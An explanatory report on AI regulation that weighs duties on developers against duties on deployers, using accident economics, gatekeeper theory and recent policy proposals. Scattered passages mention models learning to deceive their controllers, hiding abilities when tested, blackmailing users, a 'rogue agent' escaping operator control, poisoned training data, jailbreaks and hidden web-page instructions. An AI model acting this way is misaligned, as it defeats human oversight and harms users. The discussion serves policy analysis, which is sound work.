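# Regulating AI developers and deployers: who should carry the legal duty for AI risk, and how standards could define it

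## Who makes, adapts and uses an AI system, and what a chokepoint is

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place duties on the companies that build AI systems, on the organisations that use them, or on both. Lawmakers have to choose because an AI system usually passes through several organisations before it affects anyone, and each knows and controls different things. In the United States, state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators from the Institute for Law & AI. Such legislation differs widely in aim and target. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 concerns bias in automated decisions, while SB 53, a California law of 2025, concerns catastrophic risks from the most capable models.

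### One system, three organisations

A hospital might use software to write up medical consultations. The chain behind that software begins with the *developer*, the company that trains a large language model. Such a model is a program that produces text after learning patterns from a very large body of writing. It is general-purpose, so it can draft a contract, write computer code or summarise a consultation. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, through an enormous number of arithmetic operations. That number is the model's *training compute*, which engineers and lawmakers write as a power of ten, such as 10^26. Training compute is a convenient metric for legislation partly because cloud companies that rent out computing power charge by usage and so already measure it closely.

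A second company builds a clinical-notes product on the model. Its software records the consultation, transcribes it, sends the transcript to the model with instructions on how a medical note should look, and returns a draft to the doctor. The company may also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further, in this case on sample notes, to change how it behaves. This company is a *downstream developer*. The hospital, which uses the product in its own work, is the *deployer*.

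| | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, test results and, where its contracts allow, the text that customers send | The model itself, for every customer | Access to the model, for one customer or for all |
| Downstream developer | Transcripts, drafts and doctors' corrections from many hospitals, if they share them | Instructions, fine-tuning, automatic checks, the choice of model | The product, at every hospital that bought it |
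| Deployer (the hospital) | The patient, the doctor, the finished record and what happened next | Who uses the product and how carefully doctors check the drafts | Use on its own wards |

Suppose a draft gives ten times the drug dose that the doctor dictated, and the doctor signs it without noticing. The developer may have known from its tests that the model sometimes gets numbers wrong, but it did not know that this number would end up on a prescription. The hospital knew the patient and could have caught the error, but it did not know how often the model makes that kind of mistake. The notes company had some of the developer's knowledge and some of the hospital's.

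The table assumes that the developer keeps the model on computers it controls and lets customers use it over the internet. Some developers publish the weights instead. Anyone can download such an *open-weight* model, run it on their own machines and fine-tune it. The developer cannot see how downloaded copies are used or switch them off, so it can influence them only through what it does before release.

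The names for these roles vary. Under the European Union's AI Act, the model's developer is the "provider" of a model, the company that sells the notes product under its own name is the "provider" of a system, and the hospital is a "deployer". The Institute for Law & AI calls companies that turn models into products "application deployers", which would make the notes company a deployer. An organisation can also have several roles. Google rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, trains models and sells applications. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model to write its own notes is both a downstream developer and a deployer. The Institute advises attaching rules to the role played in bringing about a harm, regardless of which organisation plays it.

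### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a stage in a supply chain that everything passes through and few actors control, so a rule applied there affects every later stage. The clearest examples in AI are upstream of the developer. The Institute for Law & AI puts NVIDIA's share of the market for AI chip design at 80 to 95 per cent. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that leading chip factories use. Officials who want to restrict access to advanced chips therefore have to deal with only a few companies.

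Developers of the most capable models are also few, and a security flaw in one of their models can reappear in every product built on it. Their hold on the market is weaker than ASML's, though, because customers may be able to switch to another developer. The Institute points out that where newcomers can enter a market easily, rules that bind only existing suppliers may push the activity towards less scrupulous ones. Chokepoints can also lie near the end of the chain. For example, a person who follows a model's instructions for making a poison still has to buy the ingredients, and an online marketplace can refuse the sale.

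Acting early in the chain restricts harmless uses along with harmful ones. Restrictions on chips, for example, limit medical research as much as weapons work. A few outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful no matter who produces them or why, and a developer can try to block those without knowing anything about the user. But most harms depend on context. "Fifty milligrams" may be the right dose for one patient and dangerous for another, and only somebody with access to the consultation can tell which.

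### The least-cost avoider

The economics of accidents offers one long-standing answer to who should bear a duty. According to Coleman (2005), in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that society should minimise the sum of what accidents cost and what it costs to avoid them. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, expresses the same goal as minimising *x + p(x)h*, where *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident at that level of care and *h* is the harm it would do. Some accidents are therefore not worth preventing, because prevention would cost more than the expected harm.

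The goal suggests a rule for choosing who should carry the legal duty. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) proposed placing accident costs on the party that "can most cheaply avoid them", whom lawyers call the cheapest cost avoider or *least-cost avoider*.

Some invented figures show how the rule works. Suppose dose errors in the notes product would cost $10 million a year across 200 hospitals, and any one of three precautions would prevent them all. Each hospital could pay $40,000 a year for a second reader, or $8 million in total. The developer could spend $3 million a year on better training. The notes company could spend $500,000 a year on a check that compares every dose in a draft with the recording. Each precaution costs less than the harm, but the notes company's is the cheapest, and a law requiring all three would cost $11.5 million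 a year without preventing any more errors. Now suppose that fifty companies sell products built on the same model and each needs its own check. The checks would cost $25 million a year in total, while better training would still cost $3 million, so the developer would become the least-cost avoider. Much of the argument over AI regulation is about whether one repair to the model would fix a given problem for everyone downstream.

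Often nobody knows the figures. Calabresi and Melamed's second-best rule for that case is to put the cost on whoever can most easily bargain with the others, since that party then has a reason to pay the true least-cost avoider to act. In the hospital chain this might be the notes company, which has contracts with both the developer and the hospitals. The rule still leaves room for dispute. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a user who relies on false medical information from a chatbot. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company behind the application could have added warnings, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it.

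Coleman's objection is more fundamental. Calabresi replaced the question of whether A should compensate B for the harm A caused with the question of what society should do about accidents in general, and he treated cost as what matters about them. Coleman came to think that this had done more harm than good because it obscures wrongs and rights. A patient who receives ten times the proper dose may feel wronged, and showing that a software company could have prevented the overdose for less money than the hospital does not establish who wronged them. Calabresi and Melamed themselves listed efficiency as only one ground for allocating rights, alongside the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice.

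### Gatekeepers

The dose error was an accident, but many of the gravest worries about AI concern people who do harm deliberately, such as a fraudster who uses the same general-purpose model to write thousands of convincing emails to hospital staff. The fraudster could prevent the harm most easily, by not committing the fraud, but may live abroad under a false name. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) examined when the law should turn instead to someone who neither commits the wrong nor chiefly profits from it, but can disrupt it by refusing to cooperate. He had in mind the lawyers and accountants whose services a company would need to carry out a fraud.

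Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions that Kraakman set for making such a party liable. In plainer words:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers deters it.
2. Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or too weak.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
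4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the harm that enforcement can do to innocent third parties. A developer that closes accounts on slight suspicion will turn away security researchers as well as fraudsters, and one that reads every message to find fraudsters will also read messages from hospitals.

The third condition deserves the most attention for AI developers. In a later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, Kraakman (1998) wrote that the success of gatekeeping against deliberate wrongdoing depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can go elsewhere. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can refuse someone access, but refusal won't stop a person who has already downloaded an open-weight model of similar ability, whether released by that developer or a competitor.

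Gatekeepers do different jobs, some much more demanding than others. Zittrain describes Kraakman's three types: whistleblowers report misconduct they come across, bouncers turn away customers who fail a simple test, and chaperones watch and influence a client through a long relationship. A developer that checks its customers' identities is a bouncer. The developer would have to be a chaperone to notice that a notes company had begun to use its product for something improper.

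Early internet law shows how such duties can backfire. In 1991 a federal court in New York treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor of what its users posted, and so not liable for defamation it had no reason to know about. In 1995 a New York state court held Prodigy to the stricter standard of a publisher because it had tried to screen its message boards. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by screening less. Congress overrode the decision by statute the following year. A law that ties an AI developer's liability to the control it keeps over its model could similarly tempt the developer to give up that control, for instance by publishing the weights.

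Scholars have since found Kraakman's conditions hard to satisfy in practice. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that lawmakers can justify gatekeeper liability only where, combined with liability for the people and companies directly at fault, it deters wrongdoing more cost-effectively than the alternatives, and that few lawmakers can show this convincingly. The AI supply chain is a further complication because the developer, the notes company and the cloud provider could each block some misuse. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, a study of business transactions, extends the theory to gatekeepers who depend on one another to deter fraud. It finds gaps in American securities law where several firms share the work and no rule requires them to cooperate.

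### Rules before harm and liability after it

Whichever party lawmakers choose, they can act before harm occurs or after it. A rule can require the notes company to test its product before any hospital uses it, while liability lets an injured patient sue afterwards. Liability also gives a company a reason to prevent harm if it expects to have to pay for it.

Liability takes two main forms. Under strict liability the injurer pays for any harm it causes, and under negligence it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. Shavell shows that in a simple model both lead injurers to take the right amount of care, but they have different effects on the amount of risky activity. A careful company avoids liability for negligence at any scale of operation, so the negligence rule does little to limit scale. The rule also has little influence on conduct that courts find hard to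 judge as careful or careless. Shavell gives the example of research and development.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) bases the choice between liability and regulation on four questions: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

An argument that often favours liability for AI is that a developer knows its model better than an official does and can choose its own precautions. An argument against liability is that the developer may be unable to pay for the harm. Economists call an injurer "judgment-proof" when the harm it may cause exceeds what it owns, and such an injurer has too little reason to be careful. A small notes company could be in this position after a few serious injuries, and even a very large developer could be after a catastrophe. One remedy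 is to make a richer party liable for harm the poorer one causes, as employers are for their employees. But Kraakman's survey reports that if the richer party cannot monitor the poorer one, shifting liability to it is unlikely to reduce accidents, and can make matters worse by relieving the party that was careless. This limit bears directly on developers.

Some injurers also escape liability because nobody traces the harm to them. A patient may never learn that the wrong dose came from software. By Shavell's arithmetic, if injurers pay for only one harm in four, courts would have to award four times the damage to restore the proper incentive. Shavell also cites estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. But most of that expense arises only after somebody has suffered harm, whereas regulators and companies pay for inspections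 and paperwork every year.

The Institute for Law & AI notes that rules set before harm occurs are more valuable where the harm is irreversible or happens too fast for a remedy, as with an attack on a power grid. But such rules require officials to foresee the harm, which is difficult for a technology with so many uses. For less clear-cut cases, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that combining regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and liability is weaker when injurers cannot pay or are never sued.

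### The three positions

Advocates of regulating developers argue that a few companies make the choices that every later use depends on. They say that duties on those companies, triggered by their size or by the computing power behind their models, protect the most people with the least enforcement. Advocates of regulating uses argue that harm depends on where and how people use a model, so the duties belong with deployers such as hospitals, banks and employers, and with the agencies that already supervise them. Advocates of dividing the duties argue that each organisation in the chain should be responsible for the risks it can best see and control, and should tell the others what they need to know.

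## The case for regulating developers

The argument for placing the legal duty on developers is mainly about severe risks, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or deceiving the people who are supposed to control it. Advocates say the developer has already made the most important choices by the time such a model reaches a hospital or a bank.

### Two versions of the argument

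*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) starts from three problems. A model may have a dangerous ability that nobody predicted or noticed. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is available. And models spread, because developers publish them, thieves steal them and competitors reproduce them. These problems make one another worse, because a developer can't guard against an ability it doesn't know about, and it can't take back the weights if it publishes them before discovering the ability.

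The paper's proposal has three parts. Experts from industry, universities and civil society would write safety standards for developers. Developers would register with a regulator and report to it. The regulator would enforce the standards through fines and, if the risks became grave enough, licences. Under the standards, the results of safety tests would determine how a developer could release a model. If an assistant helps scientists design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, the developer might offer it only to customers whose identity it had checked. If an assistant could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it. Some of the paper's 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that such rules could bind.

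In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the company as a whole, for example once its spending on AI research passes a set amount. They argue that many risks come from what a developer does with its models, staff and secrets together. Suppose a developer has a very capable model with no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Neither may look alarming alone, but someone inside the company could combine them. A regulator examining one model at a time would miss this risk.

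They leave open what the law should then require, from publishing information to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear power plants. In June 2026, shortly before he was due to join OpenAI, Ball proposed that government-certified auditors check each developer against its own published safety framework, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*.

The two papers draw on six premises, though they give them different weight.

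| Premise | Anderljung and colleagues | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies build the most capable models | An assumption, which they say needs more scrutiny | Five to ten companies in the United States |
| Dangerous properties arise in training, where users cannot detect them | Central, mainly for unexpected abilities | Central, mainly for deception |
| Only the developer can test for them and correct them | In part: outside experts should test too | In part: the public depends on what developers find out |
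| Some risks arise before anyone deploys the model | Theft and internal use | Central, and extended to trade secrets and disloyal staff |
| One correction reaches every product | A benefit to small companies that build on the model | Used in reverse: one failure reaches every product |
| A regulator can watch ten companies but not a million | Implied: criminals who misuse models are beyond its reach | Explicit: government expertise is scarce |

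### How few developers, and for how long

According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so few companies do it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that each company can do so only once or twice a year. Rules for these training runs would not affect the rest of the industry. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an account of British AI policy, notes that the Labour Party proposed a similar approach in its 2024 manifesto, which promised binding rules for "the handful of companies" behind the most powerful models.

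"Frontier" can mean models at the current cutting edge or models above a certain level of danger, a distinction Toner and Fist draw in their summary of expert workshops held in 2023. Only a few companies can be at the cutting edge at any time, whatever training costs. But a law meant to prevent disasters can rely on regulating a few developers only if few companies can build a dangerous model, and that number grows as training gets cheaper and methods spread. Anderljung and colleagues accept that if millions of people could build such models, governments might have to put more effort into regulating use and protecting society against misuse.

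*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, and warns that rules based on a company's characteristics may miss them. One more capable company barely changes the number of developers, so DeepSeek is weak evidence against the claim that they are few. It is better evidence that they are not all large, and a law covering only very large companies would have missed it.

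A government may also have no power over the few developers that exist. The companies with the most advanced systems have their headquarters mainly in the United States, China, France and very few other states (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024), so most governments would need to regulate companies based abroad. Governments can still set conditions on the models that people in their own country use. Anderljung and colleagues consider this promising, because people are unlikely to emigrate to use a different model and developers want these customers. However, a developer may prefer to leave a small market, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* considers Britain vulnerable to this.

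### What the developer can see and change

Anderljung and colleagues report that models' overall performance improves fairly smoothly with more computing power and data. Some skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, seemed to appear suddenly, though other researchers dispute whether those jumps were real. The case for regulating developers does not depend on them, because a general-purpose model can attempt so many tasks that nobody can test them all.

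Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried about how a model tends to behave. If it learned to deceive people in training, that tendency is "baked into" it before any customer uses it, and a customer such as a hospital has little chance of finding it. The customer may also be the victim, and they point out that rules about how people use a model make little sense when the model blackmails or defrauds its users.

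Developers are also the ones who can address such a property. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that they can change the training data or teach the model to refuse certain requests, and that their customers can do neither. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concentrates on developers because they "control the basic nature" of what systems can do and how they behave, and it leaves out companies that only deploy those systems. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, although they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs.

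This part of the argument would fail if most dangerous behaviour came from what others do to the model later, and some of it does. Connecting the model to a search engine or other software can add abilities. Fine-tuning can also add abilities, and it can remove safeguards for as little as $200, according to Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*. Users also notice flaws that developers miss. Anderljung and colleagues mention a user who discovered, years after OpenAI released GPT-3, that the nonsense word "solidgoldmagikarp" made the model malfunction. But users can't repair the flaws they find, and a habit of deception would probably be harder to discover by chance than a malfunction.

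People other than the developer can also test a model. Anyone with suitable computers can test an open-weight model, and Anderljung and colleagues want independent experts to examine every frontier model, particularly before release. A developer that keeps its weights private controls what those experts see, but a law could require it to give them proper access. The developer would still have that legal duty even if outsiders did the testing.

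Unreliable tests may be a bigger problem. The Centre for Future Generations warns that a sufficiently advanced model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. A legal duty to test would then produce false reassurance, no matter who ran the tests. The Centre concludes that governments should decide which systems are too risky to build, and demand guarantees of safety, before development begins.

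### Risks before anyone else has the model

Frontier developers use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues). Hospitals and banks don't have the model during this period, so rules for them can't reduce the risk from its internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers increasingly use their internal models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

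For most products, a check before sale is early enough. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) cites clinical trials for medical devices as an example, but argues that powerful AI is different because merely possessing it can put the public at risk. Someone may steal the weights, or an employee may misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. Ball and Ramakrishnan extend the point to risks beyond the model itself. A foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build its own system. A company might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or it might quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such failures.

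This premise depends least on the others. Even if training were cheap and every deployer could spot every flaw, the developer would still have to protect its own weights and supervise its own staff. The premise would fail if internal models were no more dangerous than those already on sale, since a thief or a disloyal employee would then gain little from them. But Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of model, so internal models are sometimes more dangerous.

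If the premise is right, a law that applies only from public release applies too late. Anderljung and colleagues therefore consider licences for development as well as release. They cite two American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing, and most laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a rule that only delays release could increase the danger, because the developer could keep using the unreleased model to build a more capable one. This would widen the gap between the company's models and those available to everyone else. The essay tentatively advises delaying release only if development and internal use slow down too.

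### One correction, or one failure, for every product

When a developer retrains a model that it runs on its own computers, every product that depends on the model can change with it. If fifty products depend on the model, training it better can cost less than checking each product separately. Anderljung and colleagues expect small companies to benefit, because they could build on a model with more confidence if its developer had already dealt with the severe risks.

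The correction does not reach open-weight copies that people have already downloaded, and fine-tuning may undo it in other copies. It also does little about harms that depend on context, and Anderljung and colleagues concede that how harmful a model's behavior is may depend "almost entirely" on context. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) likewise treats developers' lack of context as a weakness of relying on them.

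Failures in a widely used model can spread as far as corrections to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies use every day. Even if the system had no catastrophic abilities of its own, an attacker could disrupt many products at once by hiding instructions in web pages it reads or planting malicious text in its training data. They liken the risk to that of a large financial institution. *From Turing to Tomorrow* makes the same comparison, but calls this reason for regulating developers more speculative than the others.

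Ball and Ramakrishnan also use banks, along with drugs, to explain why the law should apply to the company. Drug development is slow, and the process changes little from year to year. Once a pill has shipped, nothing the manufacturer does will normally make it more dangerous. American law therefore regulates drugs product by product. A bank's products change quickly, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so many rules apply to the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier developers are more like banks, because a model's safety depends on its developer continuing to watch for attacks, update the model and control who can alter it.

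The comparison fits a model that stays on the developer's own computers. A downloaded open-weight model is more like the pill, because the developer can no longer control it. Unlike a pill, however, the model can be modified by other people. Drug rules apply to more than manufacturers. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a drug company must prove that a medicine is safe enough to sell, doctors must prescribe it properly, and patients may not sell it on. Aviation law also places duties on the aircraft manufacturer, the airline and the pilot.

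### Ten companies or a million

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that government expertise in frontier AI will stay scarce even if money is plentiful, so a law should not spread it thinly. An agency with 100 technical specialists could assign ten to each of ten developers, but if it had to supervise a million deployers, each specialist would be responsible for 10,000. GovAI's *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* describes a similar problem with companies in the middle of the supply chain, which modify models. They are numerous, varied and rapidly increasing in number, so direct rules for them would be hard to enforce and might harm innovation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* argues that most of the economic gains from AI will probably come from using it, so a country loses less by regulating development than by discouraging adoption.

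The comparison of numbers assumes that one agency would have to do all the work. Many deployers already have a regulator, and a bank supervisor can examine how a bank decides on loans without understanding how a developer trained the model. Even ten companies may be very hard to supervise if officials can't judge what the companies tell them. Koonin, in a sceptical working paper for the Hoover Institution, argues that enforcement at the global frontier is fundamentally different from that for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses, because compliance is hard to verify. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expect the public to keep depending on developers for knowledge of the risks, even under strong regulation, and grant that this may be disturbing. SmarterX sees the same obstacle to Ball's later plan for auditors, because the people able to audit a frontier developer are the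 ones developers pay enormous sums to build models.

A regulator that depends on a few companies for its expertise may come to favour them. Anderljung and colleagues list this among the dangers of their proposal, along with the risk that licensing would concentrate power in the licensed companies. They suggest that regulators consult independent experts, rotate staff between roles and make officials wait before taking jobs in the industry.

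Support from developers therefore needs careful reading. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing of models above a threshold of training compute. Independent evaluators would assess the risks of hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. OpenAI published its proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) finds that the two differ sharply, because the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not stop a release.

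A developer's willingness to let a government veto its products deserves some weight, but a rich company may also gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Amodei worries more that regulators will slow down applications of AI than that they will miss risks in them, and Anthropic sells models to the businesses that make those applications.

### Necessary, or enough?

People in this debate often conflate the claim that the law must bind developers with the claim that binding developers is enough.

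The first argument is much stronger. If a model may have learned to deceive people, or if someone may steal its weights, no rule for hospitals or banks will remove the danger. A law that leaves out developers then relies on their goodwill and their fear of lawsuits, and a catastrophe could cost more than any of them could pay. One such risk is enough to justify a legal duty on developers, if it is serious and they can reduce it. The number of developers affects how easy the law is to enforce, but not whether they should have a duty.

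The second conclusion follows only if we also assume that no serious harm depends on what people do with a model after it leaves the developer. Neither of the main papers claims this. Anderljung and colleagues call frontier regulation "one part of a broader policy portfolio". Ball and Ramakrishnan say that AI regulation should not consist only of rules for large developers, and that some rules about use may be justified. GovAI expects duties on upstream developers to be necessary, but adds that downstream developers may need their own rules where they can still raise a risk to an unacceptable level. Toner and Fist say that frontier regulation would address only a small fraction of the policy problems that AI creates. Algorithmic discrimination and job losses, for example, do not come mainly from the most advanced systems.

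Narrow systems, which perform one kind of task, are the clearest omission. Ball and Ramakrishnan set aside software that processes insurance claims or recognises faces, although its mistakes can seriously harm the people affected. Anderljung and colleagues leave out narrow models even when these are dangerous. They cite researchers who set a drug-discovery system to look for poisonous molecules and obtained more than 40,000 candidates, some of them known chemical weapons. They argue that someone who deliberately builds a dangerous narrow model is easier to identify and hold liable, so more targeted laws can deal with the case. That argument applies less well to a model built for a good purpose. Toner and Fist consider it an open question how to treat systems like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and might pose serious risks in a more advanced form.

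The other large gap opens when dangerous abilities spread to developers behind the frontier. Anderljung and colleagues collected examples of how quickly abilities can spread. In 2023, people posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online within a week of Meta offering it to approved researchers. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a language model that outperformed it. Outside researchers took two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2. A model that could help make a weapon could spread in the same ways.

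Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no "very good answer" for a world in which many developers can build such models. If there were still few enough developers to manage, a second set of company rules might cover them. Otherwise, governments might try to restrict who may possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They still consider frontier rules "necessary" in that case, because the most advanced developers would keep creating new risks that society would need to learn about.

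Frontier rules could also give governments time to prepare. If a dangerous ability first appears at a company that must report it, governments can work on defences before others reproduce it. Some defences lie outside the AI industry. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of companies that make DNA to order, which can screen orders for the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens.

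## The case for regulating uses and deployers instead

Screening DNA orders for dangerous designs works regardless of which AI model produced them. Advocates of regulating uses would apply the same logic across the economy. They would let companies train models freely, and the law would apply where a model begins to affect people, for example in a clinic, a bank or a recruitment process. Some want new rules for risky applications, while others mainly want officials to enforce existing laws and courts to make wrongdoers pay for harm.

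### Tools with many uses

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard responded to Anderljung and colleagues' proposal for safety standards and licences. He argued that a model is a mathematical function that turns one set of numbers into another, and that training it cannot be harmful in itself because the model does nothing until somebody connects it to a system that can act. He also argued that because a general-purpose model can attempt almost any task, its developer cannot rule out misuse any more than the maker of a pen or a computer can. In his view, a developer could come closest by keeping the model private and offering the public only a narrow, controlled service.

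Perault (2025), writing for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, makes a similar case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. He writes that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but has no special regime for making hammers. He adds that lawmakers held people liable for what they did with the protocols that carry web pages and email, rather than putting duties on the protocols themselves. Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?* cites the computer scientist Andrew Ng's comparison with electric motors, which can end up in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argues that it makes more sense to regulate those products than the motors.

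Cars are a harder case for this side. Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, observes that a car manufacturer must take care that its cars are safe for carrying people, but need not stop a buyer from driving a bomb into a market. The manufacturer still has a substantial duty to everyone who uses the car as intended. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. Its developer may sell it for medicine, programming and customer service at once, and much of the harm will therefore come from ordinary use.

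The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that AI also differs from guns in how far its makers can prevent misuse. Nobody can make a gun that works for defending a home but not for murder, whereas AI developers are already building safeguards meant to block harmful requests and allow the rest. According to Computing and Society, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a legal duty to make models safe would achieve much, because determined users can "jailbreak" a model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. But those safeguards can still stop other users. The tool comparisons show that a developer can't promise safety, but they don't show whether it can reduce the danger cheaply, which will vary from one kind of harm to another.

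Howard's claim that training is harmless also overlooks the risks inside the developer's own company. A use-based law could cover some internal use, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that it could apply to a developer that set its model to trade on financial markets. Theft is harder for such a law to address, because a thief who copies the weights will ignore rules about their use. Howard expects thefts through hacking, bribery and blackmail, and counts them as a reason not to restrict access, since restriction makes the weights more worth stealing. But as long as a developer keeps dangerous weights private, the developer has to guard them, because no deployer can.

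### What the deployer knows

The best argument for regulating uses and deployers is that the same mistake by the same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. Leaving a detail out of a novel's summary for a book club endangers no one, but leaving an allergy out of a patient's summary for a surgeon endangers the patient. A rule about the model will therefore often be too strict for the book club and too lax for the hospital.

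The deployer also has information that the developer lacks. A bank knows which applicants it refused a loan and can compare refusals between groups. An employer knows which candidates it interviewed. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, concluded that the context of deployment matters to a system's actual effects and that nobody can identify every risk beforehand. From the New World's *Contra Kitchen Sink AI Regulation* quotes that conclusion and agrees with it, but criticizes the agency for wanting accountability at every stage of the supply chain. The essay proposes limiting new rules to training data and final deployment, which would spare the many small companies that adapt models in between.

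An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that certifying a model as safe before release is practically impossible, because a regulator would have to anticipate every harmful task, every setting in which the model might operate and every tool it might use, including tools that do not exist yet. The essay proposes continuous evaluation in real use, modelled on how society supervises drivers and doctors.

However, a law that lists dangerous uses would go out of date just as one that lists tests would. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier models may open up new kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity, which legislators are poorly placed to predict. General laws against fraud or negligence avoid this problem because courts can apply them to uses that legislators did not foresee.

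In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing software Drupal, gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to delete an article from a website. The surrounding software determines whether the agent has permission to delete anything, whether an editor must approve, and whether anyone can restore the article. The people who build and configure that software therefore control the last step before harm. Buytaert agrees only partly with Howard and Perault, because he would also hold developers responsible for testing and for the decision to release a model.

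Knowing the patient or the applicant does not help a deployer find deception that a model learned in training, and Ball and Ramakrishnan regard this as a basic limit of use-based rules. Sabotaged training data can be just as hard to find, because the model may malfunction only when a particular event occurs later. A bank might check such a model against thousands of past loan applications and find nothing wrong because the event had not yet happened. The bank could still limit the damage by giving the model few permissions, which works even if nobody understands the flaw, but this protection weakens as the bank hands more work over to the model.

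Alexander Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, has sympathy for both sides. In an interview with Farrar (2026) in *Harvard Expert*, he asked why governments should treat AI differently from other products. He said that frontier models and catastrophic risk get disproportionate attention, while most people will meet AI in finance, healthcare, employment and education. He also thinks officials can regulate it without deep technical knowledge, because they understand people and what matters to them. Yet he was worried about autonomous agents, and an agent that escapes its operator's control has no deployer in the usual sense. He hoped that a recent "rogue agent" episode involving OpenAI and the model repository Hugging Face had been a wake-up call.

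### Competition and open release

Perault argues that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated law and a startup can't, so rules on building models would leave consumers with fewer developers to choose from. a16z has a financial interest in this argument because it profits when the startups it backs succeed. That is no reason to dismiss the argument, but the firm's claims about cost need the same scrutiny as a large developer's enthusiasm for licensing. A law can also exempt small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative threshold of $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development would exempt almost every startup.

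Exemptions do not address Howard's deeper worry, which is that letting only a few companies hold the full version of a very powerful technology gives the people inside them an advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them. A licensing board that decided which companies qualified might become the most powerful group in the world. He prefers broad access to open models, so that experts everywhere can look for threats and build defences.

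Duties on developers could discourage such openness. Howell imagines a law making artists liable for any offence caused by other people's adaptations of their paintings, under which few artists would allow adaptations. A developer liable for every modified copy of its model would have a similar reason to keep the weights private. The a16z podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?* contends that uncertainty about regulation already discourages open releases. Duties on developers may also face a constitutional obstacle in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing regime should include free-speech protections regardless.

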